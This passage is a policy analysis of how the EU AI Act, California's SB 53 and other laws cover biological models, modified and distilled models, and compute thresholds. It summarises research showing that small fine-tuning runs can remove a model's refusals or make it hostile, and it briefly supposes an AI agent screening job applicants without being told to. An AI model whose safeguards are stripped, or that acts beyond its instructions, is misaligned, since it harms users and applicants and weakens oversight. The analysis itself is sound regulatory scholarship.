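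Neither model generates human language, or pictures or video from text, so on the ordinary reading of the guidelines neither counts as general-purpose, however much computation went into it. Both therefore also fall outside the upper tier, because the Act allows the Commission to designate a systemic-risk model only if the model is general-purpose.

Hopkins, a policy adviser at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, calls this a dangerous blind spot. She argues that a chatbot might help more people attempt a biological attack by explaining laboratory methods, while a biological model might make an attack far worse by improving the pathogen. The Act's upper tier covers the most capable chatbots but, as the Commission reads the law, appears to leave out the models most relevant to the second risk.

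She proposes two ways to bring biological models under the Act without changing it. The Commission could declare that protein and DNA sequences are language, since the guidelines never specify human language. Or it could use the exception for models that fail the test but are still general.

The language argument is the weaker of the two. The Commission singled out language because people can use it to communicate and reason about almost anything, which they can't do with ESM3's amino acid sequences. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, share Hopkins's concern but read the guidelines as referring to human language.

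The exception for unusual models is more promising. ESM3 can generate new proteins, predict their structures, work backwards from a structure to a sequence, and describe what a protein does. A biologist would probably call these distinct tasks, while a lawyer might call them all protein design. The best argument for the biologist's view is that the Commission accepts that a model that only generates images can be general-purpose because images have so many uses, and proteins also have many uses.

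Hopkins goes further and argues that even narrow biological models could qualify if other tools can use their output, as when one model writes a viral genome and another predicts how harmful it would be. This reading is too broad, because almost any software can pass its output to other software, so the word "general" would exclude very little.

The Act contains evidence both for and against covering biological models. Recital 99 gives text, audio, images and video as typical outputs of a general-purpose model. But recital 110 lists biological weapons among the systemic risks, and Annex XIII, which sets the criteria for designating systemic-risk models, gives biological sequences as an example of an input or output type. Qureshi and colleagues take this as a sign that lawmakers had biological risks in mind. The evidence is good but not conclusive, because a chatbot also trained to process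 DNA sequences would fit the annex without any change to the guidelines.

#### The version anyone can download

Qureshi and colleagues concentrate on the smallest version of ESM3, which has 1.4 billion parameters and is free to download, and state that its training took 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That figure almost certainly belongs to the large version, to which Hopkins attributes it, and the discrepancy affects the remedy. Using the 771 billion training tokens that Qureshi and colleagues give, the formula produces only about 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP for the smallest version, less than a hundredth of the stated figure. For the large version, with 98 billion parameters, it produces 4.5 × 10²³ FLOP, and two or three passes over the same data would account for the rest.

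If so, the small version falls well below the Commission's threshold of 10²³ FLOP. It would have needed about 15 passes over its training data to reach it. Declaring protein sequences a language would then cover the large model, which customers can reach only through the company's own service, with safety filters, but not the small one, which a malicious user could copy and run unsupervised. To cover the small model, the Commission would have to rely on the exception or on recital 98, since the model has more than a billion parameters.

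Size is a poor guide to danger in biological AI. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a survey of 1,196 models released since September 2024, finds that a lack of good data seems to limit progress in the field more than a lack of computation does. Where developers report training compute, it ranges from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁴ FLOP. Most of the models come from universities, and about one in five is an adaptation of an existing model. Even a revised test would exclude nearly all the models in the survey.

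#### How much the gap matters

Replies to Hopkins have mostly been sympathetic. A 2025 note by the law firm CMS, *Could biological AI slip through the regulatory gap?*, repeats her warning for clients. Halstead had already argued in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that such tools may pose greater risks than chatbots and probably need their own policy.

Scientists disagree about how dangerous current models are. Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier: designing the agent, building it, learning from tests and turning the agent into a weapon. They based this judgement on the model's documentation and did not test it by experiment. They cite Peppin et al. (2025) for the opposing view that current biological tools, though very capable, are unlikely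 to add much to the real-world risk. An attacker would still need materials, equipment and laboratory skill.

Those physical obstacles are the strongest reason not to panic about the gap. Wang and colleagues recommend strengthening them, for example by screening and monitoring the supply of biological materials and by licensing researchers who handle dangerous agents. Such controls work whichever model the attacker used. Wang and colleagues also raise the possibility that AI could find routes to a weapon through materials that nobody monitors, which would make the controls less reliable.

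Other safeguards are limited. The EU's export controls cover some biotechnology but do not list biological models, as Qureshi and colleagues note, and they would not stop misuse inside the Union. Few biological models have voluntary safeguards either. Epoch AI found documented safeguards in 95% of the most advanced general language models but in only 1.4% of other biological models. Evo 2 and the downloadable ESM3 are among the exceptions, because their developers left certain sequences from dangerous pathogens out of the training data. But anyone who downloads a model can train it further on the missing data.

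Part of the gap comes from the guidelines, and the Commission could close that part on its own by revising the output condition, or by deciding that a model such as ESM3-large is general-purpose and then designating it. The rest comes from the Act itself, under which a model can be classified as a systemic risk only if it is general-purpose. A model that only predicted which mutations would help a virus evade vaccines would be more worrying than ESM3 but much less general, and it could not reasonably be said to perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". The gap is systematic because a model can be dangerous without being general. Qureshi and colleagues suggest amending the Act so that the Commission could designate a dangerous model whether or not it is general, though they expect that to take a long time.

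A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, did something similar. It required developers of the most advanced models to report to the government, and it set a separate computation threshold for models trained mainly on biological data. That threshold was a thousand times lower than the one for other models, according to NTI's *Risky Business*. Developers did not have to show that a biological model was general or decide whether DNA was a language, so the order avoided the problem the EU faces. But because the threshold still relied on computation, it would have missed small models.

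In May 2026, ten months after publication, the download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still offered only the original text. The guidelines allow for revision when technology or experience requires it, and the Commission has said that it may in future use test results as well as computation to judge a model's generality. The Commission has also proposed a European Biotech Act. Qureshi and colleagues think it could include rules on biological models, but they describe such initiatives as early-stage.

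### The delay to the rules on uses

The duties for high-risk uses, which were originally the core of the Act, do not apply yet. Lawmakers postponed them in July 2026 through an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explain that the technical standards were late, as were the national bodies that would supervise compliance and check products. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* dates the amending law's entry into force to 27 July, six days before the main high-risk duties would have applied.

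Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* sets out the new dates for high-risk systems. The other dates did not change.

| Duties | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices, such as social scoring | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
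| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Transparency rules, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot, generally apply from August 2026, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*. The Omnibus also added a ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent, which takes effect in December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page.

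Until December 2027, companies that sell tools for ranking CVs, scoring exams or assessing borrowers have no duty under the Act to manage the tools' risks, keep logs, check the quality of their data or design them for human oversight. Discrimination and data protection law still apply, and the Act already bans software that infers workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. But a rejected applicant cannot count on the company having done the preventive work that the Act was supposed to require before the tool went on sale.

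The developer of the underlying model, by contrast, already has to document it and inform the companies that build on it. The rules that lawmakers thought of second have therefore taken effect first. This leaves Europe, for now, with something close to the broad but shallow rules that Wang and colleagues warned about.

Some systems may avoid the duties for longer. The European Commission explained before the amendment that high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin have to comply only if someone significantly modifies them, except that those used by public authorities must comply by 2030. The Omnibus keeps a grace period for older systems, so a later start gives companies more time to release systems under the easier terms.

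The Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders* criticises the Omnibus as a sign that the EU is narrowing the Act's scope. This does not quite describe the new dates, because recruitment is still on the list of high-risk uses. It better describes another amendment, which tightens the definition of "safety component", a label that can make AI in a regulated product high-risk. Whether a component has a safety function now depends on the purpose its provider has given it, and software intended only for convenience, efficiency or better performance has no safety function.

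## Who is responsible when a general-purpose model is adapted

The AI Act places most of its duties on providers, but a model often passes through several companies before anyone uses it to make a decision. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, sorts these companies into model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. Fine-tuners train a finished model further on a smaller dataset, for example so that it handles legal language better. Integrators build the model into a product.

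Suppose a developer releases a language model. A second company fine-tunes it on CVs and job descriptions. A third uses the fine-tuned model to build a tool that ranks job applicants, and a retailer buys the tool to hire shop staff. If the tool marks down older applicants, the cause could be the developer's training data, the fine-tuning, the tool's instructions to the model or the retailer's own settings.

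### Duties along the supply chain

| Company | Role under the Act | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Provider of a general-purpose AI model | Document the model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training content |
| Fine-tuner | Usually not a provider | Agree in writing to help the company that makes the ranking tool |
| Toolmaker | Provider of a high-risk system | Manage risks, check data quality, design for human oversight, assess the tool before selling it |
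| Retailer | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign someone to oversee the tool, tell applicants about it |

The developer's duties already apply. The others depend on the rules for high-risk uses and start in December 2027.

The developer has to hand over its documentation without waiting for a request. According to the European Commission, the documentation covers the tasks the model is meant for, its acceptable-use policy, what a company needs in order to run it, and where the training data came from. If the developer breaks the rules, a company that builds on the model can complain to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these duties. But developers have until August 2027 to comply for models on the market before August 2025, so the toolmaker may have to wait if it relies on an older model.

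The toolmaker needs more than this general documentation to show that its product treats applicants fairly. The European Commission's *Article 25* page gives the rule as amended in July 2026. The provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a model, tool or service for it must agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the supplier will give. The rule covers the fine-tuner, which otherwise has few duties.

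The Act leaves the content of these agreements largely to the companies. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, sees some benefit in this flexibility, but warns that suppliers may refuse to serve makers of high-risk systems if their own obligations are unclear. Another difficulty is that many companies rent models through a cloud service, so the toolmaker may have a contract with the cloud company but not with the developer or whoever supplied the fine-tuning data. That contract will not help much if the cloud company doesn't know how the developer trained the model.

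A retailer that buys an AI tool for ranking job applicants remains a deployer as long as it uses the tool as sold. It can become a provider by making a "substantial modification", which is a change that the original assessment did not anticipate and that either alters the tool's purpose or affects its compliance. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a retailer that starts using such a tool to assess existing staff for promotion, feeds in attendance records and adds a feature that analyses video. These changes probably make the retailer the provider of a new high-risk system, which needs a new assessment.

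Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might lower the score needed for the shortlist, using a setting that the toolmaker supplied, or the toolmaker might replace the underlying model with a newer version. Much depends on the toolmaker's original assessment, which can cover many later changes in advance. The fewer it covers, the more likely it is that a customer who adjusts the tool will have to pay for another assessment.

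### The one-third rule

The EU AI Act does not specify when a company that changes a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the changed model. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission took the view that this happens only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its practical test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

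The fine-tuner in the example is nowhere near that line. Using the approximation for training compute, its work took:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10⁹) = 4.2 × 10²¹ FLOP

If the developer trained the original model on 15 trillion tokens, the training took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a third of that is 2.1 × 10²⁴. The fine-tuning used about 0.2% of that third. Both calculations use the same number of parameters, so in a case like this the rule in effect compares amounts of training data. To become a provider, the fine-tuner would have to train the model on more than 5 trillion tokens, 500 times as many as it used.

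Developers do not always reveal how much computation they used. If the modifier cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a fixed one:

| Original model | Substitute threshold | The example as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Has systemic risk | A third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.13% |
| Any other general-purpose model | A third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP | 13% |

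The second substitute can be much stricter than the ordinary rule. The model in the example took less than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so it is presumably in the lower tier. If nobody outside the developer could work out its training compute, the threshold would fall from 2.1 × 10²⁴ to 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, and the fine-tuner would cross it by training on about 80 billion tokens. A developer that keeps its figures secret can therefore cause its customers to become providers after less fine-tuning.

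A modifier that crosses the threshold has limited duties. Its documentation needs to cover only the modification, and its copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the data it added. If it is based outside the EU, it must also appoint a representative in the EU. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified version does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission within two weeks and take on all the upper-tier duties.

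Many companies fine-tune models through the developer's own online service, where it is not always clear who has modified the model, because the customer supplies the data and the developer keeps the model. The Commission suggests in a footnote that control over the model's parameters may be important in such cases. If the developer counts as the modifier, the change is part of the original model's life cycle and the developer's existing duties cover it, however small it is. If an independent company does the same fine-tuning on its own computers, nobody has to document the change unless the company crosses the one-third threshold or supplies the model for a high-risk system.

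### How much a small change can do

The Commission expects a modification above the threshold to change a model significantly, but it cites no studies to support setting the threshold at a third rather than, say, a twentieth. Research on fine-tuning suggests that much smaller changes can affect a model's safety.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. Even if each example had been 1,000 tokens long, the same fine-tuning on the 70-billion-parameter model would take about 2.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a millionth of the substitute threshold for a systemic-risk model.

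The earlier *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) found that fine-tuning on a handful of harmful examples could remove much of a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also weakened this tendency, though less. Both studies measured models' answers to test questions, not actual harm, and the effect Betley and colleagues found was weaker in some other models. But the results are strong evidence against using computation alone to decide whether a modification has changed a model's risks.

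The Commission set a high threshold because most modifications are minor. It wants "the vast majority of developers" to be able to build on existing models without an excessive burden, and it accepts that few modifications currently meet the test. This is sensible, because a housing association that trains a model to use its own repair categories should not have to write a copyright policy for it. A lower threshold would also do little about people who deliberately remove a model's safeguards, since they are unlikely to tell the AI Office accurately what they did.

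The high threshold is harder to defend when a company fine-tunes a model in good faith, weakens its safeguards without noticing, and then supplies it to others. The one-third rule does not require such a company to repeat any of the original developer's safety tests, though that requirement would benefit the company and cost far less than the full set of provider duties.

Under the guidelines, the Commission could argue that a small but dangerous modification makes someone a provider, because the compute figure is only indicative and the underlying test includes a significant change in systemic risk. The Commission's own FAQ makes that argument harder, because it describes the one-third rule as the specific circumstance in which a modifier becomes a provider. A company that read the FAQ would reasonably conclude that a small fine-tuning run was legally safe.

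The original developer may also have to deal with some of these risks. The Commission justifies the one-third rule partly by arguing that the developer of a systemic-risk model could not reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change the risks. This implies that the developer should foresee the effects of smaller modifications and allow for them in its risk assessment. If so, the gap is mainly in the lower tier, where developers have no duty to assess such risks.

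The Act already has a better test for high-risk systems, "substantial modification", which depends on what a change does rather than how much computation it takes. Schnurr suggests that official guidance on this test should consider changes to a system's safety filters, its standing instructions and the external tools it can use, as well as to the model. Removing a filter or rewriting the instructions requires no training, so a rule based on training compute would not cover those changes.

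### A chatbot that ranks applicants against its terms

A company can also adapt a general-purpose system without any technical change, by using it for something else. Suppose the retailer subscribes to a general chatbot instead of buying the ranking tool, and the hiring manager uses the chatbot to rank applicants even though its terms forbid this.

Even though the manager breached the terms, the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 treat the chatbot company as the provider and the retailer as only a deployer, unless the company consistently excludes high-risk uses.

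Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a retailer that gives a chatbot a high-risk purpose becomes its provider as well as its deployer. The retailer must then document and assess a system that it did not build and cannot inspect.

Article 25 addresses this problem by requiring the original provider to cooperate with the new one. The 2026 amendments specify that this includes, where relevant, technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. But the duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one, so the terms that make the retailer responsible also excuse the chatbot company from helping it.

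| The chatbot company's documents | Who is the provider? | What the company owes the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Promote broad use, with no consistent ban on high-risk uses | Chatbot company | Instructions for use |
| Describe a limited purpose, with no clear ban on high-risk uses | Retailer | Documentation, known limitations and access for testing |
| Ban high-risk uses clearly and consistently | Retailer | Nothing under the duty to cooperate |

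The middle row will rarely describe a general chatbot. A broadly marketed chatbot needs a consistent ban to avoid being high-risk, and a provider that has one will usually have met the condition for refusing to cooperate. If the Commission keeps this approach in the final version, the duty to cooperate will rarely help an employer who repurposes a general chatbot.

The retailer might rely on the separate rule that suppliers to high-risk systems must agree in writing to provide information. That rule has no exception for suppliers that forbid high-risk use, and Schnurr considers it unclear whether it still binds them. Even if it does, a company that bans the use of its chatbot for recruitment is unlikely to sign a contract to support that use. It may also lack the information, because some companies build chatbots on other developers' models. Microsoft's Copilot, for example, has used OpenAI's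 GPT models.

The chatbot company may never find out what the retailer has done. Schnurr finds no direct duty on a company that changes a system's purpose to notify the original provider, and a provider with many customers cannot easily monitor how they all use its system. The retailer would have to register its new high-risk system in an EU database, but it would do so only if it realised it had become a provider. As in New York, others are unlikely to learn of the problem until the employer recognises that the law applies.

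#### When use becomes a change of purpose

In one version of this case, a company connects a general-purpose system to its own software, which automatically sends the system a job description and a batch of CVs with prepared instructions and receives a ranked shortlist. Schnurr argues that this company clearly becomes a provider, because it has given the system a high-risk purpose.

The position is less clear if a company gives all its staff a general assistant and HR staff use it to summarise CVs or compare candidates' experience, but rank the candidates themselves. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* says that even where a human makes the final decision, a system may be high-risk if its output heavily influences which candidates advance. A comparison of candidates could easily have that much influence. The draft guidelines also cover freelancers and platform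 workers, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, so using freelancers would not avoid the rules.

A manager who asks a chatbot for the ten best candidates has handed over the ranking, which is closer to Schnurr's clear case. The difference is that nobody at the company has decided to adopt the chatbot for recruitment. Schnurr worries that a low threshold would turn many deployers into providers of high-risk systems, contrary to the Act's aim of matching duties to risk. (Schnurr wrote both papers for CERRE, a think tank whose project on the Act had support from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft.)

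The concern is reasonable, since a small shop could not carry out a provider's assessment of a general chatbot. A low threshold would effectively ban using such chatbots to rank applicants, and small employers would have to do the ranking themselves or buy a tool made for it. That may be good for applicants, because a company that sells a ranking tool has to assess it before the sale. But most employers would learn of the ban only if someone told them, since a shop manager is unlikely to look in Article 25.

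AI agents make it harder to determine who is responsible. A retailer might tell an agent with access to its email and files to fill a vacancy, and the agent might screen the applicants without being told to. Schnurr argues that Article 25 is poorly suited to such cases because the high-risk purpose comes from the system's own behaviour rather than from anyone's decision to use it that way. The Commission said in its May draft that it was preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

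### Open models and developers that exclude Europe

Many companies start with a model that anyone can download. Most of the strongest such models now come from Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Companies in other countries use them because they are cheap and easy to adapt. A European toolmaker that downloads one may never have any contact with its developer.

The Act applies to foreign developers once they place a model on the EU market, which includes uploading it to a public site for download there. However, for models below the systemic-risk tier, the open-source exemption removes the two documentation duties and a foreign developer's duty to appoint a representative in the EU.

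A model that is free to download does not necessarily qualify. Its licence must allow anyone to use, change and redistribute it, although the licence may include proportionate restrictions for safety. The Commission would reject a licence that permits only research or that requires further permission once a product has a certain number of users. The developer must also publish the model's parameters and information about its design and use. The developer cannot charge for access, and requiring personal data from users generally counts as a charge.

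The Commission justifies the exemption partly by pointing to the transparency of open models. This is partly true. Unlike a customer of a closed service, the toolmaker can test a downloaded model as much as it likes and knows that nobody will change it without warning. But as the Commission recognises, the parameters do not show what data the developer used. The published summary may not be detailed enough to explain why a model marks down older applicants.

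The rule on written agreements exempts open-source tools and components but not general-purpose models. A developer that owes no general documentation to the companies building on its model may therefore still have to make an individual agreement with each one that sells a high-risk system. A developer whose model has thousands of anonymous users will not know whom to contact. Schnurr describes a similar problem when AI agents use online services, because the operators may not know that their service has become part of a high-risk system.

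#### Excluding the EU by contract

Some developers try to keep their models out of the European Union. Tencent, a Chinese technology company, released its Hunyuan-Large model in 2024 under a licence that does not apply there.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer that first supplies its model to a company outside the EU normally counts as the model's provider if that company builds the model into a product and sells the product in the EU. If the developer has excluded distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", the company selling the product becomes the provider instead. The Commission does not explain whether a sentence in a licence is enough when people in Europe can still download the model's files.

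The company that brings in such a model may have more duties than one that heavily modifies a model. The one-third rule does not exempt it, because it becomes a provider by putting the model on the market, not by changing it. The Commission limits a modifier's duties to the modification but sets no similar limit for a company that brings a model in. That company might therefore have to summarise the training data of a model that another company trained abroad, and it would probably also be breaking the licence.

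A careful company would choose a different model, and that is probably the rule's most useful effect. The rule also gives the Commission someone to pursue, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Without the rule, a foreign developer could exclude the EU in its licence and leave nobody responsible for the model there. But to enforce it, the Commission has to know which model a product contains, and this may not be clear from the product's name or interface.

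## Thresholds based on training compute and company revenue

The EU's one-third rule uses training compute to determine who is responsible for a modified model. Legislators have also used compute in at least four laws to determine which models carry the heaviest duties.

| Law | Compute line | Company line | Main duties above the line | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | None | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | Duties apply; fines possible since August 2026 |
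| California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) | More than 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million in annual revenue, for the heavier duties | Publish a report on each model and report critical incidents; above the revenue line, also publish and follow a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million in annual revenue, for the main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | Signed; takes effect in January 2027 |
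| South Korea's AI Framework Act and its decree | At least 10²⁶ FLOP, plus conditions on how advanced and how risky the system is | None for these duties | Assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, report the results to the ministry | In force since January 2026; no fines for at least the first year |

The EU's AI Act places a model in its upper tier if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes this when training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, a threshold kept in the text as amended in July 2026, which appears on the European Commission's *Article 51* page. In California, the compute threshold is part of the definition. Under the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, a general model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations is a "frontier model" regardless of evidence about its capabilities.

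### One model under four laws

Suppose a developer trains a language model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and sells it worldwide. Besides the formula based on parameters and tokens, the European Commission accepts an estimate based on hardware:

training compute = number of chips × running time × top speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved

One of the Commission's examples uses chips that perform 989 trillion operations per second at half their top speed. At that rate, 20,000 chips would take about 58 days to train this model.

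In the EU, the model's training compute is five times the threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross it. The developer can know this before training starts, because companies reserve their chips in advance. It may request an exception by arguing that the model is not among the most advanced, but the Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason for one. The upper-tier duties apply while the Commission considers the request.

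In California, the same model reaches only half the training-compute threshold, so SB 53 creates no duties for it, whatever the developer's revenue. The law only encourages the developer to report serious incidents. The model also falls below New York's threshold and outside Korea's safety duties, although Korea's general rules on generative AI, such as telling users that it is being used, still apply.

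After the original training run, the developer might spend another 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that worked. SB 53 counts this compute too, so the total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP would make the model a frontier model in California.

The developer's duties would then depend on its revenue. A developer with $300 million a year would have to publish basic facts about the model, such as its intended uses and any restrictions on them. It would also have to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone's life was in imminent danger. A developer with more than $500 million a year would also have to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, summarise its risk assessments, and tell the state about risks from its own internal use of the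 model.

SB 53 treats a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must also involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a crime or cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or escaping control. A chatbot that ranks older job applicants lower does not meet this definition, even if every employer in California uses it.

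### Why legislators use compute

Training compute is known before training and open to outside checks. It also lets legislators spare small firms without having to define them, because few firms can afford a training run that reaches the threshold. California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that they wanted to follow the most advanced models "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The 10²⁶ threshold excludes even some well-known developers. Schwab and colleagues, using third-party estimates, put France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere below it.

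The Commission allows a 30% margin of error, so a developer could properly report 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model that had used 1.04 × 10²⁵, just over the European threshold. This imprecision matters little in a law meant to find models that deserve a closer look, but it would matter more if the compute figure alone determined whether a model was covered, as it does in California.

### The veto of California's first bill

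California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed Senate Bill 1047, an earlier bill on advanced models, in September 2024. It set a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations and applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's note, describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53.

In his veto message, Newsom objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill took no account of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, and applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.

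These complaints call for different remedies. The law should cover more models if small models are dangerous, but it should regulate uses, as Wang and colleagues recommend, if the setting determines the danger. Newsom then asked a group of researchers for advice, and they published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025.

Bommasani and colleagues sort the possible thresholds into four kinds:

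- the developer, for example its number of employees or its revenue;
- the cost of making the model, including compute;
- the model itself, for example its score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities;
- its impact, for example how many businesses use it.

The researchers advise lawmakers to start from the purpose of the law. A law meant to protect start-ups might exempt companies with few staff, while one meant to prevent cyberattacks should be based on what models can do. Compute is an indirect measure of danger, and the researchers conclude that it "should not be used alone". They think it works best as a simple first filter to identify developers for closer examination.

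Tests of dangerous capabilities and measures of impact would match lawmakers' aims more closely. But experts do not yet agree on which capability tests to trust, and the developer of an open model may not know how many people use it, because anyone can copy the files.

The researchers are even more wary of thresholds based on the developer's size. Such a threshold might miss a fairly small company that builds a very influential model, as DeepSeek did, and cover a huge manufacturer that is only experimenting with AI.

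SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, follows this advice only in part. It still identifies models by compute alone. Its revenue threshold does not cover a huge manufacturer merely because of its size, since the threshold applies only to companies that have trained a frontier model. But a laboratory that raised billions from investors last year and sold almost nothing is exempt from the heavier duties. A large company cannot avoid those duties by moving its AI work to a subsidiary, because the law counts the revenue of affiliated companies together.

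Newsom's objection about false security applies to the scope of SB 53 as much as to the scope of SB 1047. Legislators acknowledged in the opening text of SB 53 that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time", so the gap in coverage is deliberate. The gap is also easier to accept in a law that mainly requires publication and reporting, because legislators promise the public less protection with such a law.

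### What counts towards the total

Modern training involves much more than one long run on internet text, so a rule has to specify which computation counts. The European Commission counts all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions.

| Counts towards the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP | Does not count |
|---|---|
| The main training run, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that change the model's parameters | Testing the model, including for safety |
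| Generating training data that is not public, including any the developer discards | Generating training data that is publicly accessible |
| Training earlier models whose parameters the developer builds into this one | Training a stronger model from whose outputs this one learns |
| | Failed experiments that only taught the staff something |

Most of these exceptions are sensible. A developer should not have to limit its safety tests to stay below a threshold, and nobody can reliably tell which public text was written by AI. The exception for learning from a stronger model is harder to justify.

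SB 53's shorter list counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes, but does not mention synthetic data or stronger models. The law defines a frontier developer as one that has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. This suggests that a small firm that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model stays out of scope unless it adds an enormous training run of its own. However, the list's wording could also be read to mean that the original developer's compute counts toward the firm's total.

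### Distillation from a stronger model

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. Suppose the teacher is the model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and it has 200 billion parameters. It generates a trillion tokens of worked answers, which takes about two operations per parameter per token. The student has 30 billion parameters and trains on 10 trillion tokens, including the trillion from the teacher.

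Writing the answers: 2 × (200 × 10⁹) × 10¹² = 4 × 10²³ FLOP

Training the student: 6 × (30 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10¹²) = 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The total is 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a quarter of the European threshold. The compute used to train the teacher model, more than 20 times as much, does not count toward that threshold.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) tested how much a student model can gain in this way. DeepSeek fine-tuned an existing 32-billion-parameter model on 800,000 examples, mostly reasoning written with the help of its much larger R1 model. The student scored 72.6% on problems from a 2024 US mathematics competition, while a model of the same size trained with extensive reinforcement learning and no teacher scored 47%. If each example was 10,000 tokens long, training on all of them once would have taken about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a five-thousandth of the EU's threshold.

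A mathematics score is weak evidence about dangerous abilities, since a student model may match its teacher in one subject but not in others. People also disagree about how much distillation explains the progress of Chinese developers. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Reuters quotes an unnamed US official on the view in Washington that distillation is the main reason Chinese developers have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese companies told Reuters that it was one factor among several.

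The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, before later amendments, treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too if the computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. Such a rule covers distilled models that the ordinary compute threshold misses, but a regulator has to find out which model each was distilled from. A company that secretly distilled a competitor's model, perhaps in breach of the competitor's terms, would have a strong reason not to disclose it.

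The European rules may treat a company that distils its own model differently from an outsider that distils the same model. A provider's later work on its own model, such as fine-tuning, belongs to the original model's life cycle, and the Commission mentions distillation as one technique that blurs the boundary between models. If a developer distils its own upper-tier model, the upper-tier duties might therefore cover the student as well. An outsider who made the same student would have a much better argument that it was a new, smaller model.

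### Computation after training and better methods

Training compute also leaves out the computation a model uses to answer a question. DeepSeek found that an experimental model, R1-Zero, solved 71% of the same competition's problems when it answered each one once. With no additional training compute, the model scored 86.7% when DeepSeek generated 64 answers to each problem and took the most common one.

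This extra computation costs money each time the model is used, which limits how many people can use it at its full capability. That offers some protection against widespread misuse, but less against a well-funded group that needs only one good answer. A developer that releases a model below the threshold also cannot know how much computation its customers will use when running it.

Better training methods gradually make a fixed compute threshold less effective. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in predicting text had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, two years after a model was trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, a developer could match its performance with 1.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the threshold.

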